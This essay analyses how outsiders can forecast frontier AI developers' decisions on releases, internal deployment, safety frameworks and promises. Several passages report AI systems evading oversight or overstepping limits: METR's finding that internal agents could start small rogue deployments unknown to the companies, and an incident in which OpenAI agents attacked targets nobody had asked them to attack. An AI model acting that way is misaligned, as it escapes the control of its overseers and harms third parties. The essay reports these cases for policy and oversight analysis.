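# How outside auditors and regulators can anticipate what AI developers will do

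## What would it mean to anticipate an AI developer's conduct?

A handful of companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI system "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available, and the companies that build such systems are frontier developers. Each company mostly decides for itself what to build next, who may use it and how much to tell the public. Auditors and regulators could check these companies better if they knew roughly what a company was going to do before it acted.

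Many of these decisions are strategic in the economist's sense, meaning that the developer considers how rivals, auditors, regulators or the public will respond. Examples include starting a large training run, letting staff use a new model, releasing or withholding a model, rewriting the company's safety rules, disclosing an incident, choosing an outside evaluator and lobbying on a law. A company deciding whether to disclose an incident, for instance, has to guess whether a regulator will give it credit for being candid or open an investigation.

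Anticipating a developer's choice means assigning a probability to it early enough for someone to act, and in a form that anyone can check afterwards. For example, an auditor might forecast a 70% chance that a company will give most of its engineers a model stronger than its best public one before 1 March. That forecast can be checked, provided that outsiders can eventually find out whether it happened. A prediction that the company "will cut corners under pressure" is too vague, because no particular event would settle it.

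### Safety frameworks and risk reports

Developers publish a good deal about how they intend to make decisions. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it measures and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that internal teams typically make two assessments, one of the model's dangerous capabilities and one of the safeguards against them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's framework defined capability levels, matched them to required protections, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. Frameworks of this kind later influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

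Companies also rewrite their frameworks, and a rewrite can be as strategic as a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An appendix now ties some commitments to what competitors do. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant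 lead, so predicting a delay under this clause requires predicting what Anthropic will believe about its competitors.

A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that its models or practices pose an acceptable level of risk. A system card, by contrast, usually accompanies a new model and describes only that model. Anthropic published its first risk report under the new policy in February 2026 and has committed to publishing one every three to six months, whether or not it releases anything. Each report covers all the company's public models and any internal model that it judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind after the August 2026 one, which contained a lot of alarming material that Anthropic had no obligation to disclose (thezvi 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).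 He praised it on the condition that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst material, and readers of the public version cannot check whether it was.

### Compliance, model behaviour and company decisions

Predicting what a company will decide is a different task from checking whether it kept its commitments or predicting how its models will behave. People often confuse these tasks, partly because the same organisations do all of them.

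Checking compliance means examining what a developer has already done. Anthropic's policy, for example, provides for an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed its own main procedures. The reviewer has an existing standard and, in principle, existing records to compare with it. Predicting model behaviour is closer to engineering. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. This finding covers the software and the safeguards around it, but does not predict what any of the four companies would do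 after reading it.

The case of Claude Mythos Preview shows how different these tasks can be. In early 2026, Anthropic found that this model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. In April the company gave it to a small number of partners for defensive work and withheld it from general sale. Anthropic stated in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision. An auditor who knew the policy thoroughly, and knew that the company had fully complied with it, still could not have used it to predict the decision. A tester who had measured the model's hacking ability would have come closer to predicting it. But the company could also have responded to that ability by delaying the release, or by releasing the model generally with strong filters. Predicting which option it would choose takes some knowledge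 of how it weighs revenue against the damage its product might do.

Mowshowitz forecasts what companies will decide. If a model technically crosses a company's risk threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. He expects the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold if the model stays under it but is obviously dangerous. If he is right, a company's own sense of what is harmful is a better guide to its conduct than the text of its framework. His forecast would be hard to score, though, because it has no probability or date, and people could disagree afterwards about what "seems harmless."

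### Hidden information and hidden action

Anticipating an AI developer's conduct is difficult because the developer knows things about its systems and plans that outsiders do not (information asymmetry). The economist Kenneth Arrow set out two forms of this problem in *The Economics of Agency* (1984). He starts from a relationship between an agent, who chooses an action, and a principal, whose welfare the action affects. The principal need not have hired the agent. In one of Arrow's examples, pollution, society is the principal and the polluter is the agent. The public is in much the same position towards an AI developer.

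With hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does. The principal may see the outcome, but cannot infer the agent's conduct from it because chance also affects the outcome. In Arrow's simple example of a driver who causes a collision, hardly anyone can see how much care the driver took, even though everyone can see the damage.

A recent example comes from Anthropic, which runs classifiers, programs that block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, and the public learned of it from the risk report of 14 August 2026. Watching for harm would not have revealed the gap, because biological attacks are so rare that a year without one is very weak evidence that the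 classifiers were on. Anticipating a developer's conduct includes anticipating carelessness as well as bad intent.

With hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not. The principal may see the agent's action and still not know whether it was the right one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes such a case. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model, "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than its best released one, and that it had no plans to release it. Outsiders can see that Anthropic is withholding the model, but they cannot observe its reasons. Anthropic told Axios it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. Mowshowitz suggests the model might instead be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or too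 useful to competitors.

The forecast depends on why Anthropic is not selling the model. If the reason is only that the model is specialised, a general-purpose successor may go on sale soon. If Anthropic is keeping it from competitors, the gap between the models the company has and those it sells will probably grow.

The developer's advantage has limits. Anthropic reported less confidence in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. An outsider with full access to the company's files would have faced the same uncertainty.

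### Who could use an early warning

An auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against evidence or a standard. An evaluator tests models or assesses their risks. One organisation can do both. METR acted as an evaluator when it tested the four companies' internal models, and as an auditor when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research (METR, 2026). Some evaluators now work inside the companies temporarily. A regulator can use legal powers that private bodies lack to demand information or change the rules.

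Advance warning mainly helps auditors time their work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, let the findings lapse when those assumptions stop holding, and conduct fresh reviews after major changes. An auditor who expects a company to hand its code review to a new model next month can plan to be there when it does and tell readers that last quarter's findings will soon be out of date.

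A few days' notice of a decision would be of little use to evaluators, who need time to build tests and find staff. Anthropic's policy asks external reviewers of a risk report to comment within 30 days, which gives some idea of how long careful work takes.

Governments could do more with a warning, and would need it sooner. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, long before there is a product to inspect. If a developer reported a new cyber or biological capability, national security experts could call for further tests or new controls. Other developers would also receive safety information, which they could use to revise their own safeguards, but only governments would receive the details of training runs.

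That restriction has a safety reason as well as a commercial one. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that if a company publicly revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own research. A published forecast could plausibly have the same effect.

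### Internal deployment and the release date

A company may use a model for months before releasing it, a practice called internal deployment. The release is the more obvious event to forecast because it has a date and everyone can see it. Apollo Research (2025), an evaluator, reserves the term "internal deployment" for systems available exclusively to the developing organisation. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work inside the company that built it, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Their definition is more useful here because a model can still help to build its successor after its public launch.

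The models a developer uses internally can also differ from the ones customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions designed to comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to read proprietary code or launch training runs.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how long developers use models internally before releasing or announcing them. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. The company was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, which it had never done before. An outside opinion given during that review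 could have affected internal use from the start, but a forecaster who had correctly predicted the date of the April announcement would have been six weeks too late to offer one. For Model 2, which has no planned release, a forecast of the release date would give no warning.

Several kinds of harm can arise before a model is released to the public. METR argued in 2025 that pre-release testing does little to address model theft, misuse by employees, or AI agents that pursue unintended goals inside the company's own systems. Kwon and Casper add that internal use affects later releases. When a company's models write its code and design its experiments, choices about internal use help determine which products exist later and how soon.

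Delaney and colleagues say the interval before release has shortened since GPT-4. If that continued, a forecast tied to release would lose less time. But they also expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. The wait could therefore get shorter for models that are released, even as a growing number never are.

Forecasting internal deployment directly is harder because outsiders have little evidence. Internal use does not generate the user reports, independent research and press coverage that a public model attracts, as Kwon and Casper point out, and regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on releases, so forecasters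 have few past decisions to learn from.

Developers disclose some of this, partly because new laws require it. Anthropic has also promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start when the company itself makes that determination, and by then staff already have the model. To be useful before then, a forecast has to be about an earlier choice, such as starting the training run or giving a new model write access to the company's code.

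## What makes a developer's choices predictable?

A company's choice is easier to forecast when the company has stable aims that outsiders know, few workable options and visible constraints, and when it would lose a lot by changing course. For example, outsiders can forecast when a company will start a training run more easily than when it will give a new model access to its code. A training run ties up thousands of chips for months, and the company has to arrange the chips, electricity and money well in advance, whereas someone can grant a model access to the code in an afternoon.

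A forecaster who knows a company's aims can rule out things the company could do but would not want to. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier will almost certainly train a successor to its best model, so the forecaster can concentrate on predicting when. The aims also have to be stable. A company's earlier decisions are weaker evidence about its next one if it has since changed its chief executive or main investors.

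Sometimes the law leaves a company few options. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game in which a government makes a rule and companies comply, evade it or leave the market. Companies are more likely to comply if evasion would cost them more, or if they fear it would bring tougher enforcement. Google and Meta pulled out of China rather than follow its censorship laws. An auditor who knows roughly what compliance would cost a company, and what the company earns in the regulating country, can roughly estimate how likely each response is.

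Physical and financial constraints mostly set upper limits on what a developer can do. The chips a company can use cap the size of its next training run. A large data centre can take years to build and connect to the power grid, so outsiders often know where a company will have computing power long before it is available. Capital limits how much a company can spend before its models pay for themselves. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so a shortage of money is unlikely to delay its next model. Contracts can also set a lower limit, because a developer that must pay for a data centre whether or not it uses it has a strong reason to keep it busy. But these constraints are much less useful for predicting how a company will divide its computing power between customers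 and research.

A company is also more predictable if it would face serious consequences for departing from what it has said. Anthropic said in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The claim is harder to doubt than it would be in a blog post, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. For that reason, even *Same Song, New Ticker*, a 2026 essay that is scathing about Anthropic, accepts that the company rescheduled something.

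### Costly signals

The prospectus is an example of a costly signal, an act or promise that is informative because a developer with different intentions would lose too much by it. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's research centre CSET apply four kinds of costly signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), by the political scientist Kai Quek, sorts the four by when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word.

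| | Cost is the same either way | Cost depends on keeping its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Sender pays later** | Installment costs | Tying hands |

A company limits its future choices when it makes a public promise that would be embarrassing or expensive to break. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. If Anthropic withdrew that access, the evaluators would notice immediately.

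A sunk cost is one that a company can't recover, whatever it does next. The effort OpenAI put into testing GPT-4 and writing its system card in 2023 is an example. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner report that researchers liked the card, but that it did less to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety. People judge a signal like this alongside everything else the company does, and ChatGPT, released four months earlier, had pushed competitors into rushing. Google, for example, had created a fast track through its own safety and ethics reviews.

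A developer pays installment costs over time. *Decoding Intentions* gives the example of Anthropic, which held back its first chatbot, Claude, until a competitor had released a similar product. The company gave up possible revenue for as long as it waited and could not recover it later.

A reducible cost is one that a company pays in advance and partly recovers if it keeps its word. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving over 100 staff to safety work, which takes them away from other projects now. The company will need them in their new jobs anyway if it trains its next model more carefully, but it will have disrupted its teams for nothing if it abandons the plan.

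A signal can separate a cautious developer from a reckless one. Suppose, for example, that a developer can sign a binding promise to release its next model only after the model passes an outside safety test. If signing convinces outsiders that it is cautious, the developer gains $200 million through extra sales and lighter regulation, but each month of delay costs it $50 million. A cautious developer has already done most of the safety work and expects to pass after one month, so it gains $150 million by signing. A reckless developer would need six months to fix its model. Signing would cost it $300 million and bring in only $200 million, so it does not sign. If outsiders initially thought the developer was equally likely to be cautious or reckless, seeing it sign would raise their probability that it was cautious from 50% to 100%.

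This works only if being believed is worth between $50 million and $300 million. If it were worth $400 million, perhaps because the company was about to sell shares, the reckless developer would sign too and outsiders would learn nothing. An easy test would also ruin the signal, because signing would cost the reckless developer only $100 million if it could pass after two months.

Quek also tested whether people believe costly signals. He asked 1,707 American adults about an imaginary country that threatens war over a piece of territory, and varied how much the threat cost the country on a scale from 0 to 10. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than no cost, but a cost of 2 did not. Reducible costs made it more credible even at 2. Members of the public judging imaginary countries may not think like auditors judging companies, and the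 experiment could not show whether participants were right to believe the threats. Still, the results suggest a developer shouldn't expect much credit for low-cost signals.

### A race between developers

Developers also watch each other, and what they learn can change how careful they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

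A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. Here *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners. For three levels of information, the paper works out the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

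Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. They all choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the risk of disaster is zero with two teams, because both choose complete safety, and 60% with five.

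Once each of the two teams learns its own capability, a weak team knows it is probably behind, so it takes more risks to compensate. A team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/2, and the overall risk of disaster rises from zero to 33%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the risk rises again, to 42%. The leader always wins, but its safety level depends on the size of its lead. If the lead is 0.3 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.2. It would prefer that small chance of success to its rival's victory, which is worth nothing to it. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety level to 0.3.

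So knowledge of rivals' progress can increase the risk even if nobody's intentions change, but it doesn't always. With two teams and both *e* and *μ* at 0.5, the formulas give a 50% risk if no team knows any capabilities, 78% if each team knows only its own, and 67% if every team knows both. When teams are less hostile and cutting corners makes a big difference, sharing information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. But in this model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than either.

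The result depends on the strong assumptions that there is a single winner, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that each team chooses its safety level once. Real developers release models every few months, can add safeguards after an accident, and can lose customers if they are careless. The teams in the model also cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy could make agreements harder to reach.

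The model also covers only knowledge of capability. Knowledge of a rival's precautions could well reduce the risk. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, points out that competitors would benefit from knowing that a company is taking precautions, because they could then avoid cutting corners to keep up. This is another reason for the split Kolt and colleagues propose, in which only governments see the details of training runs.

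Nobody can measure *e* or *μ* for real companies, so the model's percentages are not forecasts. The model does predict that a leader will be more careful when its lead is longer. Anthropic's policy similarly ties a delay to having a significant lead.

### Does profit alone predict conduct?

A much simpler theory is that developers do whatever makes the most money. Training a frontier model is so expensive that developers depend on investors and large technology companies, which expect a return. A company that gave up too much profit for safety would lose its funding and computing power to competitors. According to this theory, companies that stay at the frontier must maximise profit whatever their founders believe, so a forecaster should study their accounts instead of their mission statements.

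Many people inside the companies accept part of this argument. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The statement describes every company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI put it more strongly, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (quoted in Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

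But companies sometimes give up revenue. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale and waited until 9 June to release Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. A forecaster who looked only at the next quarter's revenue would have expected an earlier release.

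Founders can also change their minds. Amodei writes in his September essay that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. Two developments in 2026 convinced him that companies must now improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

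His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for anyone else. The essay was therefore good evidence that evaluators would get more access, but weak evidence about how fast Anthropic would go.

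Anthropic's actions after the essay were mixed. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no safety incident had caused the delay.

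*Same Song, New Ticker* gives a commercial reading of these events. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products that bring in money, including two new models ten days before it listed its shares. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though the essay notes that index funds also had to buy them that day. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was similarly critical when Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

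Boards and legal forms have had some effect at OpenAI, but less than their designers hoped. The board of its controlling nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within days after investors and most of the staff objected. The nonprofit's legal status helped it keep control of the business in 2025, when OpenAI dropped a plan to end that control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, and removed its cap on investors' returns.

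Staff can push in either direction. OpenAI's employees helped bring Altman back in 2023, while the employees who signed the July 2026 statement wanted governments to be able to slow the race. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, resigned in the weeks before Amodei's essay with warnings about a race to superintelligence. Amodei doesn't give the resignations as a reason for changing his mind, and the timing alone doesn't show that they were.

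Defenders of the profit theory can explain all of this if they count reputation, goodwill with regulators and rules that slow down competitors as forms of profit. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI supported compulsory independent audits. Defenders could then explain this support as a way to burden OpenAI's rivals. But if OpenAI had opposed the audits, they could have explained that as a way to save money. A theory that fits both decisions cannot help anyone forecast which one the company will make. It becomes useful only when someone specifies which profits count and over what period.

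Over a few months, profit predicts the timing of most releases quite well, but it did not predict the decision on Mythos. These cases suggest that a developer will usually release products at a competitive pace, will sometimes accept a delay of weeks or months if it has found a specific danger, and is very unlikely to stop competing. Most of the evidence for voluntary delays comes from Anthropic, so forecasters have less reason to expect them from other companies.

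### Why good information may not be enough

An outsider who knew a company's aims, finances and constraints could still fail to predict what it would do. One reason is that the same facts can support more than one stable outcome. Suppose each of two developers gets a payoff of 3 if both slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 2 if it races, whatever the other does. Both slowing down and both racing are stable outcomes, because neither developer can do better by switching alone. Which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

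In this example, a developer should slow down only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. If both developers' estimates rose from 60% to 70%, both would slow down instead of continuing, even if their money and technology stayed the same. Altman's position in September 2026 was a bit like this. He told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate, according to Devor in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. The next day he publicly agreed with Amodei's essay and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Agreeing publicly is easy, but evaluators inside both companies could give each one better reason to believe that the other had slowed down.

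The biggest decisions are also hard to predict because very few people make them. A forecaster can estimate how thousands of customers will respond to a price rise because individual quirks largely cancel out, but this doesn't work for one chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He considers it possible to build AI safely but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Predicting whether Anthropic would stop therefore means predicting what Amodei and a few colleagues will believe. The same is true on a smaller scale of the delay to its next model, which the company says it will extend if it is not satisfied with its security by January.

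Government officials can be just as hard to predict. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes US policy in mid-2026 as proactive but volatile. In an executive order on 2 June, the government asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release, a period reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying. Soon afterwards OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request. Someone who correctly predicted what OpenAI wanted to do could still have been wrong about that release.

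Sudden gains in capability can make a developer's past decisions a poor guide to its future ones. In January 2026, a forecaster could reasonably have assumed that Anthropic would sell its best new model soon after finishing it. The hacking ability of Mythos changed the company's plans and, according to the Stimson Center, also prompted the June executive order, which changed what the government would allow. Forecasters can prepare for some such surprises by making conditional forecasts, such as the probability that a company will withhold a model if that model can break into well-defended networks on its own. But they can do this only for capabilities that someone has thought of in advance.

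## How well have developers' promises predicted what they did?

A developer that promises to test every new model for biological risks before release is in effect forecasting that it will almost certainly do so. Outsiders can therefore score promises like other forecasts, by counting how often the company did what it said.

A company can withdraw a promise before it comes due, so anyone relying on one needs to estimate both the chance that it will still stand when it matters and the chance that the company will then keep it. If these are 70% and 90%, for example, the chance of both is 63%. The overall chance of the promised action is somewhat higher, because the company might do the same thing even after withdrawing the promise.

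### Promises to governments

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed up in July 2024. The commitments included testing models, labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

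The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, forecasters can learn more from a company's existing practices than from whether it signed.

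Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which is too high to match the company scores it lists.) They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps sell the models.

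Companies may have kept their word more or less often than these scores suggest. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good security but say little about it to avoid helping thieves. Other scores are too generous. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they didn't make models that produce any. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with a child-safety organisation, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also couldn't show whether companies acted because of their promises.

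At the international AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Eight of the twenty had still not published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Few promises are easier to keep or check than publishing a document. The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

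The frameworks that companies did publish are often too vague to break. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median grade was 18%, and grades ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The grades measure what the frameworks contain, not whether companies follow them. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Such a phrase gives outsiders almost no information about whether a company will pause, and the company can't break its promise by not pausing. More specific promises are possible, since a framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 54%.

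### How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their frameworks

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company could deploy a model only if its risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or below. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed the "medium" level. The company can now deploy a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" those risks.

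The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this exception.

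Someone relying on the 2023 rule would have expected OpenAI to require the same level of safety whatever its rivals did. Since April 2025, anyone forecasting OpenAI's safeguards has also had to forecast what its competitors will do. But OpenAI must announce any change, so it should at least be easy to find out whether the company has used the clause.

OpenAI's stricter rule for models with "Critical" capability, its highest level, was to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. The rule faced its first real test in August 2026, when the company determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a partial halt. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models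 it meant to deploy. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Smaller-scale training continued, including some work on Astra in computing environments that met new security standards.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. It released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The promised halt could end as soon as OpenAI specified the safeguards, which could happen quickly or take years. Anyone who took "halt" to mean a long stop would therefore have been badly wrong about the release date. To judge whether OpenAI kept the promise, outsiders would need to know when it settled on those safeguards and what work it did before then.

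OpenAI also predicted in the 2025 framework that it would update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the company was still rewriting it in August, when it already had early evidence that Astra might have reached that level.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In February 2026, 29 months later, Anthropic made this promise conditional on what its competitors did. A forecaster who took the original promise at face value in 2023 would have expected Anthropic to stop in 2026 if its safeguards weren't ready, even if nobody else did. Nobody can say whether Anthropic would have kept the promise, since by its own account it had not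 yet faced a situation in which it would have to pause while less careful developers carried on.

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. Versions 3.1 and 3.3 mostly clarified or redefined terms, and it's hard to say whether they made the policy stricter. The table sorts the main changes in the other six revisions, though the sorting is partly a matter of judgement.

| Version | Stricter | Looser |
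|---|---|---|
| **2.0** (October 2024) | New threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research | Six months between full tests instead of three; no fixed safety margin in tests |
| **2.1** (March 2025) | New threshold for models that could help states develop weapons | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| **2.2** (May 2025) | None | Main security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
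| **3.0** (February 2026) | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | No unconditional promise to pause |
| **3.2** (April 2026) | An oversight trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | None |
| **3.4** (July 2026) | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public risk report | Fewer staff must see the full report |

Five of the eight revisions made something stricter and five made something looser, but the changes aren't equally important. Since 2025, most of the stricter rules have concerned reporting and oversight, while the largest loosening removed a limit on what Anthropic could build. An outsider who relied on the 2023 policy would have expected Anthropic to disclose less and limit itself more firmly than it later did.

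Anthropic followed its policy closely in the first year and then changed it. Anthropic (2026) lists four ways the company fell short that year. For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and the tests in one area were not designed to provide the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses made its models much riskier. It then extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Predictions of Anthropic's testing schedule based on the original policy would have been off by three days in the first year and by up to three months after that.

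### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

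- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
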